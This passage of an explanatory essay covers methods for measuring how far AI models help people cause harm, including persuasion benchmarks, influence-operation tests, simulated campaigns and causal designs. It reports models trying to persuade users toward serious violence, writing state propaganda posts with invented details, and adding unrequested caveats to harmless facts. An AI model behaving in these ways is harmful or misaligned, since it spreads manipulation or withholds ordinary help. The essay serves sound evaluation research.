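Researchers can't ask participants to cause serious harm, so they use a *proxy task*, a safe task that should draw on similar skills. Participants in the trials by Hong et al. and Romero-Severson et al. did real laboratory work, but only parts of a larger process, with the equipment already in place. Gupta et al. covered a longer process, but only on paper. Trials of physical skills may miss problems in obtaining supplies or joining the stages, and written plans may not show how hard they are to carry out.

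Persuasion can also affect a test of ability that uses written plans, because the score depends on what an expert believes about the plan. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* warns that AI may raise scores through superficial fluency or length. If fluency and detail make a plan seem more feasible than it is, the apparent operational uplift is partly the effect of persuading the expert. Hiding which plans had AI help does not remove this effect, since the experts still read the text. One check would be to have an editor rewrite all the plans in the same plain style before the experts score them.

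Vaccaro and colleagues propose a more general remedy. They would describe tasks along several dimensions, calculate how similar the tasks are, and trust a proxy only if its results predict results on similar tasks. Their example of an adequate standard is an R² above 0.25 on new data, meaning that the proxy predicts more than a quarter of the variation in the other task. This would make the choice of proxy less arbitrary, but a proxy could meet the standard and still leave almost three quarters of the variation unexplained. Researchers can also check the prediction only between tasks that are safe enough to run, so they would still have to assume that it holds for the dangerous one.

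Trial participants are also proxies for the people whose performance is of interest. In *RCTs for Frontier AI Governance* (2026), Paskov, Wei and colleagues interviewed 16 people who had run or were running uplift trials. One had used law students to study legal work because practising lawyers were too expensive. In studies of misuse, students or professionals have to stand in for people with different motives and constraints. A student may give up where a determined person would continue, or may persist longer because the sessions are paid.

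### Control groups that use AI or refuse to go without it

People in the control group of an uplift trial can often cheat by opening a chatbot on their phone, whereas those in a drug trial usually can't obtain the drug. One practitioner interviewed by Paskov and colleagues expected such cheating to be much more common in uplift trials than in drug trials.

Hong and colleagues supplied laptops and phones that blocked AI tools, including the AI summaries in search engines, and kept the two groups in separate rooms. Even so, 4 of the 76 people in the internet group admitted to occasionally using AI. Excluding them did not change the conclusions. Other practitioners suggest an "amnesty" after the trial, in which participants can admit to using AI without losing their pay.

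If a trial offers only a small reward for success, participants may not try, and the results will reflect effort as much as ability. A large reward gives them a reason to work hard, but Paskov and colleagues point out that it also gives the control group a reason to cheat. Paying participants more for following the rules would prevent some cheating, but they would have less reason to finish the task if the bonus didn't depend on it.

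People may also refuse to work without AI. METR (2026), an organisation that tests AI systems, ran trials in which software developers chose tasks from their own projects and then learned whether they could use AI for each one. In the first trial, in early 2025, AI made the tasks take 19% longer. The second began in August 2025 with 57 developers and more than 800 tasks, but some potential participants declined because they did not want to do half their work without AI.

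Among those who did take part, 30% to 50% said they had held back some tasks that they didn't want to do without AI. One participant finished none of the tasks for which AI was forbidden. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which probably made these problems worse.

In the second trial, returning developers took 18% less time with AI and new recruits took 4% less, but both uncertainty ranges included no effect. METR thinks the true gain is probably larger, because developers stayed out of the trial or withheld tasks when they expected AI to help most. Their willingness to take part and submit tasks therefore affected the result before anyone started a task. Random assignment makes only the submitted tasks comparable, so it doesn't correct for this selection. METR calls its data "only very weak evidence" for the size of the improvement since early 2025.

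The AI system can also change during a trial. One practitioner told Paskov and colleagues that a model had begun refusing more requests though its name stayed the same, and that the earlier version was no longer available. If some participants get the old version and others the new one, differences in their results may come from the update. In the trial by Hong and colleagues, the AI group received GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 during the last weeks. Everyone in the group got access at the same time, so the comparison with the internet group remains fair, but the result reflects access to a changing set of models and cannot be attributed to any one of them.

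### What a null result rules out

In a *null result*, researchers cannot distinguish the effect from zero. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* recommends stating any result with its participants, task, comparison, period and uncertainty. For example, in the eight-week trial of 153 novices by Hong and colleagues, completion of three laboratory tasks was 1.4 percentage points lower with access to mid-2025 models than with the internet alone. A simple calculation from the counts gives a plausible range from about 9 points worse to 6 points better.

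The upper end of that range was 2.62 on the ratio scale, so the trial gives good evidence against a fivefold gain under those conditions but does not rule out a doubling. A headline saying that AI "did not help" would leave this out. Whether the result is reassuring depends on how large a gain would be dangerous. Vaccaro and colleagues want researchers to set that limit, U, in advance and to claim safety only if the whole plausible range falls within it. They give a U of 5 as an example, but if a doubling would be dangerous, the same trial would be inconclusive.

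Researchers also disagree about how strong the evidence of uplift must be. Vaccaro and colleagues argue that missing a dangerous model is worse than raising a false alarm, so trials should have at least a 95% chance of detecting the smallest gain that matters. They also warn that strict corrections for testing many outcomes can hide real risks. Gupta and colleagues used one of these corrections.

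*Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* recommends an even stricter threshold for new claims, a p-value below 0.005. This means that if AI made no difference, a gap at least as large as the observed one would arise by chance in fewer than 1 in 200 trials. The threshold protects a young field from false discoveries, but it also makes null results more common. It is sensible to require it before announcing that AI helps people, but a result that fails to meet it is weak evidence that a model is safe.

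The new guidelines contain 33 recommendations, grouped under five principles: whether the score measures the intended skill, whether AI caused the difference, whether the result applies elsewhere, whether the statistics support it, and whether others can check the work. Nobody has yet tested whether following the guidelines improves trials. Small samples will remain a problem either way. The 16 trials that Paskov and colleagues discussed with practitioners had a median of 110 participants, and separating practical help from persuasion within one trial would usually take many more.

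Even a large trial with a precise null result covers only the methods it tested. One practitioner told Paskov and colleagues that a person who gained nothing from AI on one route to a goal might gain a lot on another. People also get better at using AI. Another interviewee expected little uplift for someone who had never used it, but thought the same person might succeed after six months of practice. A trial measures what people can do now, but developers deciding whether to release a model need to know what users will be able to do over the following years. Repeating a trial for each new model means recruiting and paying new participants, which takes months, so developers also rely on automated tests they can rerun whenever a model changes.

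## Automated tests and simulated campaigns

An automated test replaces the human participants with AI models. To test persuasion, researchers might have one model argue for the bus lane while another plays a sceptical resident, who rates their support before and after. They can also have the model write a leaflet and use a *judge*, another model with scoring instructions, to rate it. Some tests record only whether a model agrees to help. Researchers ask it to assist a campaign, and the judge classifies the reply.

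Automated persuasion tests on simulated people are cheap, and they can cover topics that would be unethical to test on real people. But a simulated person has no opinion on the topic outside the conversation, so researchers need some reason to trust the scores. One check is to run different tests on the same models. If the tests all measure persuasiveness, they should rank the models in roughly the same order.

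### Nine tests of the same fifteen models

*LLM Persuasion Is in the Eye of the Evaluation* (Dementaviciute, Vaitonyte and De Bie, 2026) adapted nine published tests to a common setup and ran them on fifteen models, ranging from a small 2024 model, Llama 3.2 3B, to OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1. GPT-4.1 mini played the listener wherever a test needed one, and GPT-4o was the judge.

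They compared the tests using rank correlation, which is 1 when two tests rank the models in the same order, 0 when the orders are unrelated and −1 when one order is the reverse of the other. The last column below compares each test's ranking with a ranking by general capability, based on a knowledge test and an instruction-following test.

| Test | The model's task | Basis of the score | Correlation with capability |
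|---|---|---|---|
| Subjective Opinion | Argue for a view on a social or political issue | Listener's support before and after | 0.90 |
| Rationale | Justify choosing one of two arguments | Judge's comparison with a GPT-4 text | 0.65 |
| Reduce Meat | Talk a simulated person into eating less meat | Change in the listener's stated intention | 0.63 |
| Rewrite Text | Make a human-written text more persuasive | Scoring model trained on human judgements | 0.58 |
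| MakeMeSay | Get the listener to say a codeword without noticing | Share of games won | 0.58 |
| Benign Request | Win a reluctant listener's agreement to a harmless request | Judge's rating of the attempt | 0.50 |
| MakeMePay | Play a con artist who wants a donation | Simulated dollars given | −0.04 |
| False Claim | Write misleading evidence for a false answer | Whether the listener then gives that answer | −0.57 |
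| Mislead Debate | Defend a wrong answer in a three-way debate | Shift in the other two models' answers | Not calculated |

Seven different models came first across the nine tests. Claude Fable 5.1 came first on two and last on another. One test, Mislead Debate, gave unstable results, partly because of a tight limit on message length, so the main analysis excludes it. Among the other eight, the average correlation between pairs of tests was only 0.25, and the highest was 0.73.

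Random noise explains little of the weak correlation between the tests. Dementaviciute and colleagues split each of the eight tests in half, and the two halves ranked the models consistently. Correcting for noise raised the average correlation between tests only to 0.29. The tests seem to be fairly reliable measures of different things.

The limited agreement between the tests came mostly from the weaker models. The average correlation was 0.35 among the ten smaller models and 0.00 among the five most capable. Five models are too few for a precise estimate, but regulators worry most about the release of these models, and which of them looks most persuasive may depend largely on the choice of test.

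Some of the agreement between the persuasion tests may come from general capability, since a model that stays on topic and follows instructions will probably do better on most tests. The Subjective Opinion ranking was closer to the capability ranking than to the ranking from any other persuasion test. With capability removed from the rankings, the average correlation fell from 0.25 to 0.15.

The simulated listener also affects the results. Reduce Meat uses two personas, one easy to persuade and one hard, and the model rankings from the two had a correlation of −0.30. Dementaviciute and colleagues reran two other tests with a Claude model as the listener instead of GPT-4.1 mini, and the rankings stayed fairly similar, with correlations of 0.77 and 0.83. This is some evidence that the results don't depend on GPT-4.1 mini, but both listeners are language models and may share reactions that people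 don't have.

Even if the simulated listeners behaved like people, most of these scores would not measure persuasion uplift, because only Rewrite Text compares the model's work with a human's. The others can compare models with each other, but they can't show whether any model persuades people better than a leaflet would.

### Refusals that look like weak persuasion

Several of the tests ask a model to deceive someone, and the more capable models often decline. Dementaviciute and colleagues gave a refusal a score of zero, since a model that doesn't argue persuades nobody. On a test that counts successes, the score then has two parts:

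*score = share of requests the model accepts × success rate when it tries*

If two models each succeed in 60% of their attempts, but one refuses half the requests, they score 60% and 30%. The second model looks half as persuasive, although the only difference is how often it refuses.

Leaving out refusals raised the average correlation between tests from 0.25 to 0.34. Most of the change came from a few cases in which a model refused all or nearly all of a test. For example, Claude Fable 5.1 refused every game of MakeMeSay, and both Fable and OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B refused nearly every round of MakeMePay.

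Indirect refusals are harder to count than outright ones. On the False Claim test, GPT-5.6 Sol almost never refused outright, but in 64% of its paragraphs it corrected the false claim instead of supporting it. When it did support the claim, the listener gave the false answer 91% of the time, compared with 63% for the median model. When Dementaviciute and colleagues counted only the paragraphs that supported the claim, False Claim's average correlation with the other tests rose from −0.26 to 0.38.

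This doesn't fully separate ability from willingness. A model may decline to argue for the least plausible claims, which would make its remaining attempts easier. Testing a version of the model from before its final safety training would measure ability better, but outside researchers usually can't do this, while developers can.

Refusals may also help explain why tests of manipulation correlate so weakly with one another. The average correlation was 0.56 among the five tests of honest persuasion and 0.03 among the three tests of manipulation. Excluding refusals more than halved the gap in correlation between tests of the same type and tests of different types. With only eight tests and eighteen possible ways to group them, this pattern could be due to chance.

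Counting refusals as zero measures the model as the public gets it, while excluding them gives a closer estimate of what someone could do after bypassing its safeguards. Five of the seven academic studies behind these tests did not mention refusals, so a reader cannot tell whether a low score means the model argued badly or declined to argue.

### Willingness to persuade and willingness to help

*It's the Thought that Counts* (Kowal, Timm et al., 2025) measures only models' willingness to attempt persuasion. Its Attempt to Persuade Eval (APE) has 600 statements, from harmless opinions about food to calls for serious violence. Researchers instruct a model to persuade a simulated user who starts out disagreeing, and a judge marks each message as an attempt or not. The score does not depend on whether the simulated user changes their mind, because an argument that fails with one person may work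 on another.

The judge's labels matched those of the majority of three human labellers on 84% of a sample of messages, and on 77% of those about the most harmful topics. The judge could not reliably grade how forceful an attempt was, so APE records only whether an attempt was made.

Every model tried to persuade on the harmless topics, but the models differed widely on the most harmful ones. GPT-4o tried on 59 of 100 such topics, and its rate ranged from 56% to 74% in reruns with other judges and another listener. Kowal and colleagues then asked GPT-4o for direct help with the same 100 acts, and it refused every time, even for the acts it had tried to persuade someone to commit.

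The size of this gap is less certain than the figures of 59 and 0 make it look. Kowal and colleagues report the matched comparison for GPT-4o only, and the two sets of prompts differed in more than the type of help. Standing instructions in the persuasion test urged the model to argue as hard as it could, while in the other test a user simply asked for help. Such differences in wording can affect the results. Google's Gemini 3 Pro attempted persuasion on almost all of these topics with the full instructions but on 75% with a plainer version.

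Even an exact comparison would measure safeguards rather than harm, because each of the 59 attempts at persuasion may not change anyone's mind, and a user who is refused a plan may find one elsewhere. The comparison cannot show whether persuasion or practical help is the greater risk, but it does show that a test of one cannot replace a test of the other. A developer who tested only requests for direct help would have given GPT-4o a perfect score on these topics and missed its willingness to make the acts seem justified to someone who did not yet want to commit them.

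*Revisiting Frontier LLMs’ Attempts to Persuade on Extreme Topics* (Kowal, Timm and colleagues, February 2026) reported results for newer models. GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.5 almost never attempted to persuade on the most harmful topics, so developers can evidently train models to refuse this kind of request too. Gemini 3 Pro complied with almost all such requests, compared with 35% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. A setting that makes Gemini 3 Pro reason for longer cut its compliance rate from about 90% to about 25%.

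In its own tests, Google also found that Gemini 3 Pro was more inclined to manipulate than earlier models, but did not find that it was more effective. Kowal and colleagues think it probably was more effective, because the average effect rose, but the error bars were too wide to confirm this. All three companies have since released newer models, and because the changes between versions are so large, an APE result from February is a poor guide to any of them.

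### Help with influence operations

A campaign that asks a model for posts wants practical help. In *InfoOps Bench*, Quelle, Bright and colleagues (2026) tested 17 models on this kind of help. They collected claims from outlets and accounts linked to the Russian, Chinese and Iranian states, and kept those that would be harmful if widely believed and that a fact-check had not found to be true. They then asked each model to write social media posts about these claims. The benchmark adds new claims every week, so developers cannot simply train a model on a fixed list.

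A judge model classified each reply by whether it left the claim intact, made it more harmful, weakened it or omitted it. The main measure, *integrity*, is the share of replies that weakened or omitted the claim. It ranged from 9.3% for Ministral 14B, a small model from Mistral, to 91.0% for Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5. The judge's labels matched human labels on 92.3% of a sample.

The benchmark therefore scores content as well as willingness. A test that recorded only whether a model wrote a post would have rated GPT-5.6 Sol and the three Ministral models about the same, since all four did so nearly every time. But GPT-5.6 Sol weakened the claim in 35.4% of its replies and never made it more harmful, while the Ministral models made it more harmful in more than 60%, often by inventing details.

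A model can also score high on integrity for reasons other than recognising harm. Quelle and colleagues gave the models 50 uncontroversial facts, such as France hosting the 2024 Summer Olympics. Claude Haiku 4.5 relayed only 70% of them intact, partly because it added unrequested advice about journalism, which the judge counted as weakening the claim. Some of its resistance to propaganda is therefore general caution about political posts.

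Another 50 claims were well-documented criticisms of the Chinese government. DeepSeek V4 Flash, a Chinese model, complied with only 18% of the requests about these criticisms, compared with 96% of the requests about uncontroversial facts. A model that avoids a subject for political reasons may score well on some claims without being any better at detecting harmful ones.

Quelle and colleagues state that they measured how readily a campaign could use the models, not whether the posts would change anyone's beliefs. The results don't measure operational uplift either, because the researchers didn't compare the models' posts with what campaign staff could write alone, or measure how much time the models would save. All the requests were in English, and safeguards are often weaker in other languages.

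Claims about automated propaganda can go further than such tests support. Olejnik (2025), in *AI Propaganda factories with language models*, had four small models write 11,520 replies in the voices of assigned political characters, and a judge model scored how well they stayed in character. The judge was a version of one of the four models, and no human rated the replies. Olejnik concludes that fully automated production of influence content is within reach. The experiment supports that conclusion about production, but how well a reply stays in character does not show whether it would persuade anyone.

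### A whole campaign in simulation

*IO Factory* (Olejnik, Dong and colleagues, 2026) simulates the organisation of a campaign as well as its messages. In the main runs, 10,000 simulated civilians use a social network. The campaign adds 1,000 operator accounts that share a goal, and a manager model that guides them privately but doesn't post. A matched baseline run has the same civilians but no operators or manager.

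A post can affect a civilian only if it appears in front of them. A judge then rates the post, and a fixed rule updates the civilian's belief, which lies on a scale from 0 to 10:

*change in belief = persuasiveness × trust in the source × personal weight × repetition × update rate × direction × judge's confidence*

The judge supplies the persuasiveness, direction and confidence, and the researchers set the update rate before the run. Suppose, with invented numbers, that persuasiveness is 0.5, trust 0.4, the update rate 0.2 and confidence 0.9, and that personal weight, repetition and direction are all 1. The civilian's belief then rises by 0.036. If the researchers doubled the update rate, the same post would raise the same civilian's belief by 0.072.

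Olejnik and colleagues ran 13 matched pairs for each of two campaigns. One campaign raised trust in Russia by 0.130 points and support for eating insects by 0.132, relative to the baseline. The other lowered trust in public institutions by 0.336. All three results had p-values below 0.001, so the simulation produced them consistently. But the rule had already fixed how far a given rating would move a belief, so the results do not estimate real-world persuasion. Olejnik and colleagues also state this limitation.

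The simulation is more useful for following how a message spreads. It records separately whether a post existed, whether civilians saw it and whether it changed their beliefs, so researchers can see at which stage a campaign fails. It also records what civilians write afterwards. Trust in Russia and support for eating insects rose by almost the same amount, but civilians wrote about Russia roughly three times as often. Even in this artificial setting, the volume of discussion was a misleading measure of the campaign's effect on belief.

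*IO Factory* does not yet show how much the coordination contributed. The campaign runs added the operators, their messages and the manager together, so the difference from the baseline combines the effects of more persuasive posts and better organisation. Running the same operators without a manager would help separate the two. The runs also do not compare AI operators with human ones, so they cannot show what AI adds to a campaign that people could already organise.

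## How to divide an effect between persuasion and practical help

Experiments with real people have the same problem as *IO Factory* if one AI system gives people both arguments and directions. Researchers can largely solve it by giving some people only the arguments and others only the directions. But some people may act only if they get both, and no experiment can settle how to divide the effect on them between the two.

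### A constructed example: the blood-donation session

This example uses invented numbers. A town invites its residents to give blood on a Tuesday evening. A resident comes only if they are willing and able to donate. Being able means knowing where to go and having a slot and a way to get there. At first, 20% of residents are willing and 20% are able. An AI system that argues for donating raises the willing share to 40%. An AI system that gives practical help, by finding a free slot and planning the bus journey, raises the able share to 60%.

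Suppose also that willingness and ability are independent. Willing residents are then no more likely to be able than anyone else, the arguments don't affect ability, and the help doesn't affect willingness. Attendance is the willing share multiplied by the able share:

| | No help (20% able) | Help (60% able) | Gain from help |
|---|---|---|---|
| No persuasion (20% willing) | 4% | 12% | 8 points |
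| Persuasion (40% willing) | 8% | 24% | 16 points |
| Gain from persuasion | 4 points | 12 points | |

Persuasion raises willingness by 20 percentage points in both columns, so a survey of opinions would show the same persuasion uplift with or without help. But persuasion's effect on attendance is three times as large with help, because more of the people it convinces can act. Help adds 8 points to attendance alone, but 16 when the AI system has also made more people willing.

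The separate gains of 4 and 8 percentage points add up to 12, but the two together raise attendance by 20 points, from 4% to 24%. The other 8 points are the *interaction*, the difference between the combined effect and the sum of the separate effects.

If neither AI system puts anyone off, those 8 points represent the residents who come only if they get both persuasion and help. Of every 100 residents, 24 come when they get both. Four of them would have come anyway, 4 needed only persuasion, 8 needed only help, and 8 needed both.

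The result depends heavily on whether willingness and ability are independent. If one study found that 40% of residents were willing to give blood and another found that 60% were able, attendance could be anywhere from zero, if none of the willing residents were able, to 40%, if all of them were. People who want to give blood have probably already looked up how to do it, so the true overlap is likely to be larger than the 24% expected if the two were independent.

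The two kinds of help can also affect each other. A newly convinced resident may find the address without assistance, and a reluctant one may become willing after learning how short the visit is, so either the arguments or the practical help might be enough for some people. These people make the interaction smaller because they are included in both separate effects.

### How the scale changes the interaction

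The 8-point interaction appears when we subtract percentages but disappears when we use ratios. Persuasion doubles attendance both without help, from 4% to 8%, and with help, from 12% to 24%. Help triples attendance with or without persuasion. Together they multiply it by six, which is the product of their separate effects.

Both descriptions are correct, but they suit different purposes. A blood service that needs to know how many beds to set up should use percentage points, as should anyone worried about how often a harmful act will occur. An evaluator who reported only ratios, such as the U of Vaccaro and colleagues, would find that persuasion had the same effect with and without help, and could miss that persuasion brings in three times as many extra people when help is available.

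Ratios are more useful for studying how the causes work. If an act requires both willingness and ability, and the two are independent, the ratios should stay constant. But a constant ratio doesn't prove this, since other processes could produce the same four percentages.

Researchers often analyse yes-or-no outcomes with logistic regression, which uses a third scale based on odds, the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it doesn't. Simonsohn (2017), on the research-methods blog Data Colada, warns that the sign of an interaction in such a model need not match the sign of its effect on the outcome. If attendance were 2% with neither persuasion nor help, 10% with either alone and 30% with both, help would increase the gain from persuasion from 8 points to 20, so the interaction would be positive in percentage points. But persuasion would multiply the odds of attending by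 5.4 without help and by only 3.9 with it, so the logistic model would give a negative interaction. A reader who saw only the negative sign might conclude that help made persuasion less effective, although persuasion brought in more people with help than without it.

### Sharing out the 20 points

The blood service may still want a single figure for how much of the 20-point gain came from persuasion. One way to calculate it is to add the causes one at a time. Adding persuasion first gives it 4 points and leaves 16 for help. Adding help first gives help 8 points and leaves 12 for persuasion.

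Lloyd Shapley devised the *Shapley value* in 1953 to divide a group's gains among its members. It averages each member's contribution over the possible orders in which the members could be added. Persuasion gets 8 points, the average of 4 and 12, and help gets 12, the average of 8 and 16.

| Rule | Persuasion | Help |
|---|---|---|
| Count persuasion first | 4 | 16 |
| Count help first | 12 | 8 |
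| Average the two orders (Shapley) | 8 | 12 |
| Divide in proportion to the separate gains | 6.7 | 13.3 |

The Shapley split is attractive because the shares add up to the total, a cause that changes nothing gets no share, and two causes that contribute equally get equal shares. But all four rules use the same attendance figures and give shares that add up to 20, so no further data could show that one of them was right.

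The rules differ only in how they count the 8 residents who needed both persuasion and help. The Shapley split credits 4 of them to persuasion and 4 to help, but all 8 would have stayed at home if either had been missing, so they can't be sorted by which cause brought them. The equal division is a convention that treats the two causes alike, not a finding about what happened to these residents.

We can, however, say how much attendance would fall if a developer removed either the persuasion or the practical help from an assistant that provided both. Removing the persuasion would lower attendance from 24% to 12%, and removing the practical help would lower it from 24% to 8%. These losses of 12 and 16 points add up to 28, more than the total gain, because each includes the 8 residents who needed both persuasion and practical help. The losses are more useful than the Shapley shares for choosing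 a safeguard, because the shares would understate what each safeguard could prevent.

### A four-arm experiment

To measure these four percentages in real people, researchers would use a *factorial design*, an experiment that assigns two or more treatments independently, so that it tests each one alone and in combination. Psychologists used a similar design in the 1960s to study tetanus vaccination. For the blood-donation session, researchers would exclude residents who can't donate for medical reasons, then randomly assign the rest to four groups, or *arms*, that get neither treatment, persuasion only, help only, or both.

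The conversations need to be equally long in every arm. If the combined arm gets a longer chat, its higher attendance may come from the extra time with the AI system. If it fits both treatments into the same time, each will be weaker than when given alone. One solution is to give everyone a ten-minute conversation in two halves. One half contains either arguments for donating or neutral small talk, and the other contains either practical help or small talk. The combined arm then gets both treatments at full length, and the researchers can randomise the order of the halves.

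Researchers also need to check what the AI system wrote. In the experiment by Chen and colleagues, models that were supposed to argue for a policy also told people which meeting to attend. An assistant that is only supposed to find a donation slot may mention that a single donation can save a life. Readers who don't know which arm a transcript came from can code it for arguments and practical facts. If the content of the arms overlaps a lot, the researchers should fix the instructions and start again. They shouldn't move people between arms based on what their chats contained, because the AI system may have given more directions to people who already seemed keen, and the groups would no longer be comparable.

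Each part of the process needs its own measure. A survey can record belief and willingness. A short quiz can test whether residents know the place, the time and how to book, with a small payment for correct answers so that people who don't want to donate still try to answer correctly. The quiz measures only part of ability, since a resident may know the address but have no one to look after the children. The blood service's list of who came is a better measure of completion than asking people afterwards.

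The survey and quiz may affect attendance. A quiz on the time and place reminds people of the session, even in the arm that got no help. The researchers could skip both for a random part of each arm and see whether attendance differs between those who were asked and those who weren't.

### Sample size for an interaction

A factorial experiment measures the average effects of persuasion and practical help efficiently, because every participant helps to estimate both. Half the sample gets persuasion, and the difference in average outcome between that half and the other is the *main effect* of persuasion. In the example it is 8 points, the average of 4 and 12, which is also the Shapley share. The interaction is harder to estimate because it is the difference between two differences, and each of the four averages involved comes from only a quarter of the sample.

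Gelman (2018), in *You need 16 times the sample size to estimate an interaction*, works out how much this matters. Let N be the total number of participants and σ the spread of the outcome within each arm, which he assumes is about the same everywhere. The standard error, which measures how far an estimate typically strays from the truth by chance, is then:

*main effect: √(σ²/(N/2) + σ²/(N/2)) = 2σ/√N*

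*interaction: √(σ²/(N/4) + σ²/(N/4) + σ²/(N/4) + σ²/(N/4)) = 4σ/√N*

The interaction has twice the standard error of a main effect. Because the standard error shrinks with the square root of the sample size, researchers need four times as many participants to estimate an interaction as precisely as a main effect of equal size. If the interaction is half as large as the main effect, they must halve the error again, which brings the requirement to sixteen times the sample.

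In the blood-donation example, an experiment needs about 490 people to have an 80% chance of detecting persuasion's main effect of 8 points. It needs about 1,960 people to have the same chance of detecting the interaction, which is also 8 points, and would need roughly 7,800 if the interaction were 4 points. A trial with 110 participants, the median in the interviews by Paskov and colleagues, would detect the 8-point interaction only about one time in ten.

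A significant result from an experiment this weak is also misleading. Gelman calculates that a study with an 80% chance of detecting a main effect has only a 10% chance of detecting an interaction half as large. The interaction estimates that do reach significance average more than three times the true effect, because only exaggerated estimates can pass the threshold.

Gelman's factor of sixteen is meant for comparisons such as men and women, where he expects a treatment to work somewhat differently but not completely so. Willingness and ability may interact more strongly, since an act can require both. In a follow-up with the same title, Gelman (2023) includes the case where a treatment works in one group and has no effect in the other. The interaction is then twice the main effect, and estimating either one takes the same sample size. This would happen at the blood-donation session if nobody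 could attend without help. Persuasion would add 0 points alone and 12 with help, for a main effect of 6 and an interaction of 12.

Data Colada describes how people often conclude that two factors interact because one effect is statistically significant and the other isn't. This mistake is easy to make in small factorial experiments. Suppose the town's experiment has 150 people in each arm and attendance matches the example's predictions. Persuasion raises attendance from 6 to 12 people without help, which isn't significant, and from 18 to 36 with help, which is. These results don't establish that persuasion works only when people also get help. A direct test of the interaction gives 8 percentage points, with a plausible range from about −2 to 18, so the experiment can't show that the two effects differ.

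### Measuring belief along the way

Many studies will have only two groups, one with an ordinary assistant that both argues and advises, and one without. Researchers may then use *mediation analysis*, a method for estimating how much of an effect runs through an intermediate step, such as a change of belief. The step is called the *mediator*. A common version fits two equations:

*belief = a₀ + a × (1 with AI, 0 without) + error*

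*attendance = b₀ + c × (1 with AI, 0 without) + b × belief + error*

Here *a* is the effect of the AI system on belief, and *b* is the extra attendance that goes with each extra point of belief. Their product is the *indirect effect*, the part that runs through belief. The *direct effect*, *c*, is the rest. If the AI system raises belief by 10 points, and each point goes with 0.5 percentage points more attendance, the indirect effect is 5 percentage points. If attendance rose by 20 percentage points in total, the direct effect is 15 percentage points.

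Those 15 points include any effect that the belief question did not capture, such as being reminded of the date or feeling that one had promised the chatbot to come, so they do not measure practical help alone.

The equations also assume that belief matters equally with and without the AI system. *Unpacking the Black Box of Causality* (Imai, Keele and colleagues, 2011) defines the effects more generally, in terms of how the outcome would change if the mediator changed while everything else about the treatment stayed the same. In the worked example, the indirect effect through willingness is 12 points if residents keep the practical help and 4 if they don't, and the matching direct effects are 8 and 16. Even with perfect information, then, mediation analysis gives the same two answers as adding the causes one at a time.

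Because real studies lack perfect information, mediation analysis needs a strong assumption. Among people in the same group with the same measured background, nothing unmeasured can affect both belief and action. Random assignment makes the AI and control groups alike, but convinced and unconvinced residents may still differ. For example, people who have given blood before probably believe in it more and also know the way to the session. If the researchers didn't ask about past donations, they would attribute attendance to belief when it came from experience.

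Researchers can solve that problem by asking about the background before the experiment, but a harder one arises during the conversation. If the assistant tells a resident that the visit is short, this may make her more willing and also help her fit the visit into her evening. Her knowledge, which the AI system has changed, then affects both belief and action. Imai and colleagues show that the assumption fails in this situation even if researchers measure knowledge perfectly. Practical information often makes people more willing, so studies that try to separate persuasion from help will often have this problem.

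Data Colada lists further sources of error. If a measured mediator is correlated with unmeasured ones, their effects are wrongly attributed to it, and poor measurement can create the appearance of mediation. The outcome may also have changed the mediator. Someone who has just given blood may conclude that donating is important, so researchers should at least measure belief before the session.

Researchers can test how sensitive a result is to unmeasured causes. Imai and colleagues reanalysed an experiment on news stories about immigrants, in which anxiety seemed to explain part of the stories' effect on people's views of immigration. They calculated how strong an unmeasured trait, such as a general tendency to be fearful, would have to be to overturn that finding. The finding held as long as the trait explained less than about 26% of the variation in both anxiety and opinion. A similar calculation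 for an AI study would show how strong a hidden cause would have to be to overturn the result, but not whether such a cause exists.

### Experiments that change the mediator

If belief isn't random, one remedy is to randomise it. Bullock, Green and Ha (2010), in *Yes, but what's the mechanism?*, consider this a step in the right direction, since mediation analyses without it are likely to be biased. But they argue that even experiments can't remove some threats to inference that arise mainly in studying mediators.

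In the blood-donation session, for example, researchers can't set a resident's belief directly. They can only offer something that might change it, such as a video of a patient who needed a transfusion. The video may also frighten people or remind them of the date. It changes the beliefs of only some viewers, so the experiment measures the effect of belief only for them, and they may not be the people the assistant convinces.

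Averages can also mislead when effects differ between people. Suppose one experiment finds that the assistant makes residents more willing to attend, and another finds that willingness makes residents more likely to attend. Together, these findings don't show that the assistant raises attendance by making people willing. If the assistant convinces only people without transport, and willingness makes a difference only to people with transport, both findings can be right even though the assistant's persuasion leads no one to attend. Imai and colleagues give a more extreme example, an invented population in which a treatment raises the mediator by 0.2 on average and the mediator raises the outcome by 0.2 on average, but the effect that runs through the mediator is −0.2.

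Imai and colleagues recommend running two experiments side by side. In one, researchers randomise only the treatment and observe the mediator. In the other, they randomise the treatment and also set the mediator or, if they can't, randomly encourage some people to change it. Together, these give more information than a single experiment that only observes the mediator. Without further assumptions, that single experiment can't show whether the indirect effect is positive or negative when the mediator and the outcome are both yes-or-no measures, because the range of possible effects always includes zero.

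Imai, Tingley and Yamamoto (2013) developed these designs in detail. Even with these designs, researchers can usually give only a range for the indirect effect unless they assume that the AI system and willingness don't interact. This is because setting everyone's willingness to a chosen level is different from letting each resident reach the level that the assistant would have produced.

*Explaining Causal Findings Without Bias* (Acharya, Blackwell and Sen, 2016) criticises the common practice of controlling for a mediator, a variable on the causal path, and checking whether the effect disappears, because this can bias the estimate. It proposes the *controlled direct effect* instead, which is the effect of a treatment when the mediator is held at a fixed value for everyone. In an experiment, researchers can hold the practical side fixed by giving all residents the same plan for finding a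 slot and getting there, whether or not they talk to the assistant.

In the worked example, attendance is then 12% without the assistant and 24% with it. The assistant still adds 12 points although it no longer gives anyone a practical advantage, so practical help can't fully explain its original 20-point effect. This conclusion doesn't require belief to be random. The help-only and combined arms of the four-arm experiment already provide the comparison.

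The 8 points that disappeared are harder to interpret, because they combine the assistant's effect through practical help with the interaction. They also depend on the level of help the researchers set for everyone. If nobody gets any, the assistant adds only 4 points, and 16 disappear. If some residents ignore the travel plan, the researchers haven't fully equalised practical help and may underestimate how much it mattered.

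Researchers can divide the effect precisely by relying on assumptions they can't check, or they can get a coarser answer that relies mostly on random assignment. The coarser answer is usually better for tests of AI systems because it shows something a developer can act on, which is how much effect would remain if people could already get the practical information elsewhere. Rohrer and colleagues (2022) argue more generally that a single study can rarely explain a process satisfactorily, so researchers should follow even a good experiment with others that vary different parts of the treatment.

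### Messages that do both jobs

All of these designs need a version of the treatment that persuades without helping, or helps without persuading. For some messages, like the announcement of the march, that version may not exist. Consider an invented message about the blood-donation session:

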